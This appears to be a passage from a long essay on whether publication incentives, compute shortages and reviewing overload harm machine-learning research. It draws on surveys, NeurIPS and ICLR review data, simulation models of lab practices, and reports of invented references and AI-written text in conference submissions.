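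Donoho also predicted that scaling, which means improving models mainly by spending more on computing, was unlikely to keep working over the next decade. So far, companies have kept spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It also reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, so most leading systems now fail Donoho's second condition.

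Open research has had some successes. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (learned numbers). Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection of the model's training data.

Critics mainly reply that leaderboards reward higher scores whether or not anyone understands what produced them. Donoho concedes that a winning method may be a set of random tweaks that worked by luck, and he relies on other researchers to find out. Lipton and Steinhardt's examples suggest that finding out can take years. A reproducible score reliably shows only what one program did on one dataset.

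### A defence of the paper that attacks paper counts

*In Defense of the Paper* (Lockwood, 2021) defends a different part of the system, the ordinary written paper, as the easiest format for authors to produce. Lockwood wrote it for an ICLR workshop whose organisers wanted new ways to publish machine-learning research. Anyone who has finished a piece of research can write it down, whereas an interactive article also requires extra time and skills in web design and visualisation. Large companies and well-known laboratories already have those skills, so Lockwood argues that new formats would bring them even more attention. AI tools have probably weakened this argument since 2021 by making interactive articles easier to build.

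Despite the title, Lockwood agrees with the critics about incentives and calls the publication process "broken". He shares their complaints about slicing work thinly across papers and adding needless equations. He adds that authors may try settings until a score rises, then credit the improvement to a theory they thought of afterwards.

Lockwood argues that an interactive article would suffer from the same pressures as a paper. He would rather funders gave less weight to publication counts, small specialised conferences replaced the giant ones, and authors stated their hypotheses before running experiments. Like Lipton and Steinhardt, he argues from examples.

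### Companies build the models and universities write the papers

People who blame a lack of resources often begin with industry's growing share of the field, which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson drew attention to in *Science* in 2023. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites their finding that 70% of new PhDs went straight into industry. The funding gap was already large. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the $1.5 billion that the US government allocated to academic AI research outside defence with the same amount spent by Google on DeepMind alone.

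More recent figures show that industry dominates some kinds of output but not others. The first two rows below come from Stanford HAI and the third from Hao and colleagues, who classified papers by the senior author's employer.

| Output | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 1 | 87 |
| AI papers in computer science, 2024 | 68.1% | 11.5% |
| Foundation-model papers from eight conferences, 2022–24 | 4,851 | 1,425 |

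Universities and companies jointly released another five notable models. The research group Epoch AI chooses notable models by hand, for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to who builds the best systems, but it leaves out theorems, datasets and most careful experiments.

Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024, not counting papers they wrote jointly with universities. The 2024 count could change because those papers are still accumulating citations. Academic work may have become more influential, or companies may have stopped publishing their best ideas. The second explanation fits the growing secrecy about training methods.

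New doctoral graduates may also be shifting from industry to academia. Their number in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and according to a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the new graduates took jobs in academia instead of industry. Two years is a short period, though, and graduates may have stayed in academia because companies were hiring fewer of them. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

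Industry could affect universities' research even without hiring their staff. *Towards Industrial Convergence* cites several studies that found that research narrowed to fewer topics as companies became more involved. In language processing, *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) finds that academics tend to cite other academics, and company researchers tend even more strongly to cite company papers. This could mean that ideas travel less easily between the two groups, or that the two work on different problems.

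Critics can reply that people leave universities partly because of the incentives there. If a talented researcher takes a company job to escape the pressure to publish, that loss supports both explanations.

### What four GPUs can do

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a machine, and one wrote that waits became much longer around deadlines, so the conference calendar seems to make the shortage worse.

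The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through social media, word of mouth and academic chat groups, where people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Access to GPUs also varied enormously. One respondent's American college had four desktop GPUs, while Swiss universities expected to share 10,000 of the much faster H100 chips. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a National Science Foundation workshop, describes a few hundred data-centre GPUs as typical for a university. Company clusters can have tens of thousands.

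Even so, academics can do more than many of them assume. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short training runs and calculated how long full runs would take. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. With better software settings, the same training would take 18 days on four A100 GPUs. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on the same four GPUs, far longer than most respondents could book them.

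A lack of computing power can also lead to the unreliable explanations that critics blame on incentives. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, and researchers attributed much of its success to the way it compared the two during training. Later controlled experiments showed that this method mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues think such checks would come sooner if more small groups could afford to run them. But cost doesn't explain every missing experiment, since Lipton and Steinhardt thought many papers needed only a few more days of work.

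Another survey makes computing look less important. *Resource Democratization* reports that more than 500 AI researchers worried more about finding talented people and data than about computing, with few differences between academics and company staff. A report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on the same survey and adds that most academics didn't name computing as a major reason they might leave for industry. The respondents who used the most computing worried most about access to it.

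These results don't necessarily contradict Khandelwal and colleagues. A professor may be unhappy with the university's computers but need a good student more. Researchers also tend to choose questions that suit their equipment, so someone who gave up on large models years ago may no longer feel held back.

Hao and colleagues found that papers using more GPUs received only slightly more citations, although total computing speed was more strongly linked to citations. At ICLR, rejected papers used somewhat less computing on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. A small computing budget therefore doesn't seem to prevent acceptance, at least among projects that reached submission. The data can't include projects that nobody started for lack of computers, and papers often understate the computing they used. When the researchers compared 140 papers with their authors'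 own accounts, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported.

### When money becomes another score

Funding shortages are easier to document than their effects. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, although its total funding held steady. The success rate for applications fell from 26% to 19%, which raised the average number of applications a researcher needed per grant from about four to about five.

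Money is also unevenly spread. Among 57 American computing departments that award doctorates, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a year, while spending near the bottom hardly changed. Public computing programmes only partly narrow this gap. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers and data, supported about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems.

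Allen and Taufer also explain why money and incentives are hard to separate. Universities often treat grants as a sign of excellence when deciding on promotions, so professors have a reason to study whatever funders will pay for. Well-funded universities can provide staff to help write applications, which bring in more grants. Giving out more money in the same way might therefore strengthen the pressures critics complain about. Allen and Taufer present these effects partly as concerns to investigate, and ask for surveys to test them.

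### Has progress slowed?

If bad incentives were seriously slowing the field, one might expect its systems to improve slowly. Researchers often measure improvement by algorithmic efficiency, or how much less computing a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. If the new method needs a fifth of the computing, the gain is fivefold.

Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* reviews estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, counting better data as well as better algorithms. Other recent estimates come from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds data and model size fixed, *The Price of Progress* (2025), which examines the cost of running models, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks how efficiently later models reach a capability level that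 others have already reached.

| Source | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6-fold | Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Training efficiency, 2012–2023, compared with an older design |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | Cost of running open models, after removing cheaper hardware |
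| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% range: 2 to 50) | All training, including better data |
| MIRI | 60-fold | Training needed to catch up with an existing level |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, but even the lowest implies fast progress. At 1.6-fold a year, a method would need about a hundredth of the computing after ten years. An average could still hide a recent slowdown, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, which lets researchers look for changes of pace. None of these estimates suggests that systems have stopped improving quickly.

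However, the choice of comparison can change the answer. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models of one modern type. The models' efficiency advantage over the older design grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over a standard modern design stays constant at twofold.

All these figures measure improvements in systems. They don't show whether published explanations are correct, and they reflect a new idea only when it makes a model more efficient or more capable.

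### Where the largest gains came from

Critics can also accept that progress is fast but deny that the academic system deserves the credit. Gundlach and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group tested individual changes on small models, extrapolated the results to the much larger models of 2023, and could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold.

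Most of it came from two changes. The larger was a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text step by step, with Transformers, which can compare all the words in a passage at once. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave a further 3.7-fold gain. The remaining changes contributed a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same weight, the two large changes made up 88% of the total.

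Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in 2022. These examples help the critics' case, since much of the field's progress could come from a few companies whose staff don't depend on paper counts for tenure. But both groups presented their work at NeurIPS, and the Transformer relied on attention, a technique that Bengio and two colleagues had described in 2014. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* traces the foundations of generative AI to universities. The 88% measures how much each change saved and leaves out the contribution of the earlier research that made it possible.

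The results also support the view that computing power is the main constraint. In the small experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. If the best ideas show most of their value only in large models, a university group with four GPUs may abandon a good idea because it looks unremarkable in small ones. More computing power would then help universities discover new methods as well as use them.

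This conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extended their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the field's progress came from better training data, which the experiments didn't test. Still, the research itself shows that academics can do valuable work with small models, since most of the group worked at MIT and used shared university computers.

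Even an accurate measure of progress couldn't show how fast the field would have moved under different incentives. Suppose better incentives had raised the yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 3.3-fold. After ten years, models would need about 60% less computing than at the 3-fold rate. That benefit would be large, but nobody could detect it with estimates of the yearly gain that range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

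## Does rewarding paper counts lower the quality of research?

Suppose a researcher can spend a year on either one careful paper with a 60% chance of acceptance or three quick papers with a 30% chance each. If each paper is submitted once, the researcher can expect 0.6 acceptances from the careful paper or 0.9 from the quick ones.

Now suppose the researcher can submit each paper up to three times. If the chance of acceptance stays the same each time, the careful paper is rejected all three times in about 6% of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and a quick paper in about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

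| | One careful paper | Three quick papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptances after one attempt | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average acceptances after up to three attempts | 0.94 | 1.97 |
| Chance of at least one acceptance after up to three attempts | 94% | 96% |
| Average number of submissions | 1.6 | 6.6 |

Resubmission widens the gap because the careful paper can count only once, even if it is certain to be accepted, whereas the quick strategy leaves an average of 2.1 rejected papers after the first round, each of which can be submitted twice more. Resubmitting takes the author little work, but it adds more for reviewers, since the quick papers need about four times as many reviews as the careful one.

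Researchers would have more reason to work carefully if hiring committees judged them on their best paper. When committees add up the value of every accepted paper, careful work is the better strategy only if a careful paper is worth at least 2.1 times as much as a quick one. That threshold falls to just 3% more when only the best paper counts, because both strategies almost always produce at least one acceptance. However, the committee has to recognise the better paper, since merely checking whether a candidate has published at NeurIPS still slightly favours three quick attempts.

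### The same papers before two committees

The calculation treats each attempt as a fresh draw, and NeurIPS has twice tested how close reviewing comes to that. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, but split the area chairs by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. Each paper went through the whole process twice, with separate rebuttals, and the conference accepted any paper that either committee chose. Four papers dropped out during the process.

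The 2021 chairs repeated the test with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, gives the numbers behind the 2021 percentages. The last row below follows from the other rows.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
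| Both committees rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of one committee's choices that the other rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Share of one committee's rejections that the other accepted | 17.6% | 14.9% |

Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on more than a third of the papers, and each would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices. The real committees agreed more often than that, so their reviewers' judgements had something in common, but they also differed a great deal. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after allowing for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. The 2014 figures are rough because each committee accepted only about 40 papers. Allowing for chance, the share of accepted papers that a second committee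 would also accept could be anywhere from 38% to 64%.

The last row is the most relevant to someone planning to resubmit. In 2021 the committees accepted 23% of papers overall, but only 15% of those the other committee had rejected. In 2014 the figures were 26% and 18%. In both years, a rejected paper had about two-thirds of an average submission's chance with a new committee. If every rejection cuts the next chance by a third, three attempts yield 0.82 acceptances for the careful paper and 1.54 for the quick ones, so the quick strategy still produces nearly twice as many. With the same adjustment, a paper that starts with a one-in-four chance has a 44% chance of being accepted within three attempts, down from 58%.

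The estimate for the third attempt is a guess, because no paper was sent to three committees. The adjustment may also be too harsh, because part of the drop reflects how many of the rejected papers were hopeless. In practice, authors can revise a paper before resubmitting it or choose a less demanding venue.

Many rejected papers do succeed elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS turned down in 2014 and found that at least 427, about a third, had appeared at other venues. The largest group, 72 papers, went to AAAI, whose deadline fell six days after the NeurIPS decisions, leaving little time for new experiments. Only 15 papers appeared at a later NeurIPS.

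Reviewers were also better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. Among the 414 papers accepted at the 2014 conference, review scores had almost no correlation with citations seven years later (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was 0.22, and the most cited of them had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Citations measure quality poorly, and correlations tend to shrink when all the papers have similar scores. But if reviewers can't tell a good paper from a very good one, an author who needs acceptances has little reason to keep improving a paper that is already good enough to be accepted.

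Making conferences more selective might not help either, because Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that it would make their decisions more arbitrary. Cortes and Lawrence warn employers against judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, especially early in a career, when one lucky or unlucky decision changes the total most.

### Has reviewing become more of a lottery?

Nobody has published a third experiment in which two committees review the same papers, so researchers have tried to estimate the result from public review scores. Huang fitted a statistical model to 134,912 reviews of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 and simulated a second committee for each paper that reached a decision. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no reliable trend over the nine years. When Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, the model predicted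 disagreement on 21.9% of the papers that reached a decision, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%. The method therefore somewhat underestimates disagreement.

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reaches a gloomier conclusion using scores reviewers gave before they read the authors' replies. In its simulations, a second set of reviewers would have chosen 56% of the same papers in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. A paper that a very large number of reviewers would rank in the top tenth had a 13% risk of rejection in 2023 and 25% in 2027.

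The two analyses can both be right because Huang used final scores. Reviewers of the same paper move closer together during discussion, which makes their scores look more reliable, but another group might still have reached a different view. In the 2021 experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion barely increased agreement between the committees.

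More submissions may have harmed reviewing mainly through the measures conferences took to cope. Between 2026 and 2027, the share of simulated ICLR acceptances that deserved their place fell by 5.4 percentage points. Greater disagreement among reviewers accounted for only 0.7 points of the fall. The rest came from having about three reviews per paper instead of nearly four, and from a scoring scale with four levels instead of six, which left many papers tied at the cutoff.

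If reviewers have less time for each paper, the published literature can get worse even when authors work as carefully as before. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) build a model in which review errors grow with the workload, and doubling the errors lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. The size of the drop depends on settings they chose rather than measured. They also cite earlier work describing a feedback loop in which less reliable reviewing encourages authors to submit weaker papers, which adds to the workload.

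### Bad methods without bad intentions

The authors in the opening example know the odds and respond to them. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show how rewarding output could spread careless methods even if nobody thought about the odds.

They simulate 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory puts its own level of effort into avoiding false findings. More effort prevents mistakes but slows the work. Laboratories can publish a new finding only if the test comes out positive. After every round an old laboratory closes, and the most successful of ten others picked at random founds a new one, as a professor's former student might. The new laboratory copies its parent's methods with small random changes.

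Their formulas show why careless laboratories take over. At the starting level of effort, a laboratory runs a test in about 62% of rounds and wrongly confirms 5% of false hypotheses. At the lowest level, it runs a test every round and wrongly confirms 67%. At either level, it detects 80% of true hypotheses.

| Average over 100 rounds | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 62.5 | 100 |
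| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much, mostly because so many of its false hypotheses pass the test and partly because it works faster. It therefore produces more successor laboratories. In the simulations, average effort fell towards the minimum even though no laboratory had decided to lower its effort.

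In Smaldino and McElreath's simulations, replication slowed the decline in laboratories' effort, but effort still fell to the minimum. A laboratory lost 100 times what it had gained from a paper if the result failed to replicate, and in some runs half of all studies were replications. Most careless laboratories suffered these losses, but the few that escaped had the longest publication lists.

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a programming error that had prevented laboratories from changing how often they replicated earlier work. With the error fixed, laboratories did almost nothing but replicate for a period, because low-effort replications were easy to publish. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new research brought greater rewards and replication declined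 again, so the original conclusion held.

A different assumption about effort changes the outcome much more. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) assumes that effort also helps a laboratory choose promising hypotheses, for example by working out the theory first. In one set of runs, a hypothesis had a 1% chance of being true if it came from a careless laboratory and nearly 25% if it came from a very careful one. Careful laboratories could then publish a lot honestly, and the community could settle permanently into either good or bad habits. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of effort didn't help, because being careful then brought no advantage.

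Competition for papers might favour careful groups if careful work helps machine-learning researchers find methods that really do perform better. If small, poorly controlled gains are just as easy to publish, the original model fits better. Many of the habits Lipton and Steinhardt complained about, such as leaving out ablations, also require no dishonesty and could pass from supervisor to student in the same way.

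In the model, the careless laboratory publishes more true findings than the careful one, so it would be more useful if checking took no effort. But a reader has to check 8.5 of its papers to find one true result, compared with 1.6 of the careful laboratory's. Whether the extra output helps therefore depends on how much effort each check takes. Machine-learning researchers have an advantage over the laboratories in the model, because they can often rerun a result with little effort.

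There is less empirical evidence of a decline than the model might lead readers to expect. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, covering research in the social, behavioural and biological sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 24%, but it showed no trend, so methods were persistently poor rather than getting steadily worse. They also point out that many hiring committees try to judge quality, which would weaken the selection for long publication lists. In a follow-up, *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino and two colleagues write that the process in the model needs only a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and a measure of success that people can exploit.

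### When other sciences changed the rewards

No study seems to have compared similar machine-learning researchers under different rewards, so the nearest evidence comes from other fields.

The best-known example of paying for papers is Australia, whose government began in the 1990s to distribute part of universities' research money by a formula that counted publications, with little regard for where they appeared. In 2003 the bibliometrician Linda Butler reported in *Research Policy* that Australia's share of the world's indexed papers had grown by about a quarter in a decade. Output grew fastest in journals whose papers attract few citations, and the country's citation impact fell behind that of comparable countries.

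Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström challenged this in the *Journal of Informetrics* in 2017. Using a longer run of data, they found that both output and citation impact had improved after the reform, and concluded that any effect on quality was positive. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context. The dispute is difficult to settle because the whole country changed its rules, leaving no comparison group under the old ones. Universities, journals and the citation databases also changed in the same years.

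Even if Butler was right, the result would apply only partly to machine learning. The formula paid universities, whereas a machine-learning student wants papers for a personal record. The formula also treated journals more or less equally, so publishing in weak ones was an obvious way for researchers to raise their counts. That doesn't work when an employer counts only papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but students can still submit many papers to all three.

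Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied almost the opposite reward in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, funds selected biomedical scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction. Its first renewal review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get money to wind down their work. Grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, are usually shorter, tied to a specific project and harder to renew after a failure.

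The researchers compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary grants. They weighted the prize winners so that the two groups were similar before the appointments began. After their appointments, the Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 96% more in the most-cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more often and produced more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper, as one would expect if they had started taking bigger risks.

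This supports the idea that secure funding encourages ambitious work, but it doesn't show that publishing less improves quality, since the investigators published more. The institute also gave them extra money and prestige, and it may have picked people whose careers were about to take off. Gross and Bergstrom warned, based on their model of risk-taking, that people might work less if they had security. These investigators didn't, but they were already among the most successful biologists of their generation and still faced a review after five years, so a first-year doctoral student might react differently.

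In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied the race to publish first, a pressure that machine-learning researchers will recognise. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Each structure comes with objective measures of its quality, such as its resolution and how well it fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein predicted how much attention a protein's structure would attract from what scientists knew about the protein before anyone had solved it. Promising proteins drew more competing teams, who finished sooner and deposited worse structures. The structures might have been worse because promising proteins are harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked separately at structural-genomics groups, whose funders want them to solve many structures and who care less about being first. The link between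 a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups' structures, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the problem.

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to the complaint about rushed machine-learning papers. But it concerns races on particular problems, and the structural-genomics groups that rushed less also had output targets. A race for priority can therefore do damage that an output target doesn't. Machine-learning researchers can claim priority early by posting a preprint and improve the paper later, which may reduce the conflict between speed and quality. They also have no equivalent of the protein measures, so nobody can yet repeat the study on conference papers.

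### What the scores at ICLR suggest

Review scores are the closest thing the field has to a yearly measure of quality. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* finds that the share of ratings meaning "clear accept" fell from 12.0% to 7.8% between 2023 and 2025, while ICLR kept the same rating scale. The share of papers with an average rating of at least six (just above the acceptance threshold) fell from 21% to 13%.

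The average submission therefore looked weaker. But the number of reviewed papers had grown 2.4-fold, so the number with those high averages still rose by about half, from roughly 1,000 to 1,500. Readers who could identify the good papers had more of them to read. Reviewers might also have become more reluctant to give high marks, but the share of low ratings hardly changed, which is weak evidence against reviewers having become harsher in general.

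Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found no tendency for acceptance rates to fall furthest in the research areas that grew fastest between 2024 and 2026. Submissions on datasets and benchmarks increased by 459%, while that area's acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points. This counts against the simple argument that growth mostly brought in weak papers, which might be expected to lower acceptance rates most in the fastest-growing areas. It does not rule out more complicated versions of the argument, and Xu and colleagues caution that newcomers to a growing area might be better or worse than its earlier authors, and that the same score can lead to different decisions in different areas.

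### Invented references and AI-written papers

AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that looks finished. Invented references are one of the few resulting faults that conference organisers can check for on a large scale. A language model may produce a plausible title and real-sounding authors for a paper that doesn't exist, and if the reference stays in the submitted paper, nobody looked it up.

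ICLR made such checks for its 2026 conference. Its policy required authors to disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the results. According to ICLR's retrospective, the organisers used software to extract the references from each submission and search for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the flagged references, and the program chairs checked all of them again, so that at least three people looked at each suspect paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and allowed its authors to appeal.

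They don't report how many papers this affected. Their 779 desk rejections, about 4% of submissions, cover every kind of violation. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software and benefits from publicity about the problem, reported a much higher rate. It scanned 300 of the submissions and listed 50 in which its staff had confirmed an invented reference. One in six would mean more than 3,000 papers across the conference, but GPTZero expected to find only hundreds. Perhaps its 300 papers weren't typical, or authors withdrew many of the offending papers before ICLR could reject them. GPTZero also reported that some of the 50 papers had an average rating of eight out of ten, so reviewers had liked them without noticing the invented references.

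Other conferences found similar papers after acceptance:

- At least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025 contained an invented reference, according to an independent analysis that Jessica Hullman discusses in *Machine learning research is not serious research*. That would be about 1% of the main track.
- ACL, a leading conference on language processing, found more than 100 such papers among those it had accepted for 2026, after reviewers had already caught others.

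Researchers disagree about what to do with papers that contain invented references. Hullman explains that a conference could retract them or let the authors correct them, and that the choice depends partly on how much an invented reference reveals about the rest of the paper. It proves that the authors didn't check part of their paper, but their experiments may still be right, since someone may have done careful work and then let a chatbot tidy the bibliography. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that finding errors in a paper's substance would take far more work than finding fake sources. Counts of fake citations therefore measure one kind of carelessness and are little help in judging the quality of the research.

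AI-written text has spread much more widely than fake references. NeurIPS ran a detector called Pangram on two of its smaller tracks. Among papers about evaluations and datasets, the share with an AI score of at least 50% rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Among position papers, which argue for an opinion, it rose from 28.5% to 70.5%. None of the 159 papers tested from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, scored that high, so false alarms probably explain little of the increase.

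Academic hiring can't have changed enough in one year to explain such a jump, so most of it must come from better or more popular tools. Incentives affect what researchers do with the time these tools save. Someone whose next job depends on a long publication list may write another paper, while someone with a secure post may run another experiment. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues worry about researchers writing more papers, and they blame generative AI for making thin slicing worse.

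In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the founder of Algoverse, which charges secondary-school students for help with AI research, said he had put his name to 113 papers that year, or about one every three days. NeurIPS was to host 89 of them that week. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the papers a disaster. The founder replied that they were team efforts, that he had reviewed the plans and read the drafts, and that the teams sometimes used language models for copy-editing.

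The total alone doesn't show that the papers are poor, and a count of conference papers can include workshop papers, which usually get lighter review than those in the main track. But the total does show that a paper count is a poor measure of one person's contribution. The pressure to publish also seems to reach the company's customers, who haven't started university yet. They or their parents presumably believe that a published paper will help them get in.

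## Does a larger literature slow the uptake of new ideas?

If researchers can't find the good ideas in their field's literature, the field could slow down even if every paper were sound. In the best-known argument of this kind, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) claim that when a field publishes too many papers a year, researchers fall back on work they already know, and new ideas stop displacing old ones.

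### Where citations go in crowded fields

Chu and Evans analysed about 91 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, using the Web of Science, a large citation database that sorts papers into 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they compared the number of new papers with where the year's citations went. In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest subject, citations shifted towards the most famous papers as the subject grew:

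| Papers published in the year | Citations going to the top 1% of papers | Citations going to the least-cited half |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also kept their places for longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked each field's 50 most-cited papers every year and correlated each ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. The typical correlation was 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one publishing 100,000.

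A few new papers still reached the top of large fields, and they got there faster than successful papers in small fields. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a successful paper took a median of nine years to enter the most-cited 0.1%, compared with less than a year in a field with 100,000. Chu and Evans infer that papers in crowded fields rarely gain readers gradually through reference lists, and that a paper that doesn't become famous almost at once probably never will.

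Chu and Evans attribute the slowdown to overloaded readers. People with too much to read judge a new paper by how closely it resembles work they know, so authors cite famous papers to show where their own fits and avoid ideas that are hard to relate to existing work. New ideas also compete with each other for attention. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile, where a slow trickle can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but a fast stream causes small slides that interfere with one another.

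The data fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because citations don't record what anyone read. Older fields also tend to be larger, and age alone might lead them to settle on a few classic papers. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans control for subject and calendar year and find that ten times as many papers raises the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of almost 0.25, so size alone seems to explain well under half of the pattern. But they also followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same person's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 0.1% when the field was ten times larger, which newcomers with different habits can't explain.

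A field can advance even when its citations are concentrated on a few papers. Chu and Evans concede that molecular biology has advanced, although the same 1976 paper on measuring protein has been its most cited every year since 1982. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) treats concentration as a healthy sign in language processing. In 1991, researchers working on parsing (working out the grammar of a sentence) compared their results with different earlier papers. By 2000, most of them used the same few papers for comparison. The study connects this change to what the sociologist Randall Collins called rapid discovery science, in which researchers agree enough about problems and methods to build quickly on each other's results.

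Historical evidence also poses a problem for the theory. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found that citations became less concentrated and a smaller share of papers went uncited, even though science grew enormously. That study followed changes over time, while Chu and Evans related citations to field size, so they could both be right. Still, the critics of machine learning are worried about growth over time.

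### Would it apply to machine learning?

Artificial intelligence was one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, but the data stop in 2014, before most of the growth in conference submissions. The Transformer appeared in 2017 and soon replaced LSTMs as the standard design for language models, a change that would be unlikely in a field stuck on its classic papers.

But the Transformer is a weaker counterexample than it looks. It became famous almost immediately, as Chu and Evans expect of the rare ideas that succeed in a large field. It has also been the standard design for most of the years since, while the literature has grown faster than ever. That may be because nobody has found a better design, or because somebody has and few people noticed.

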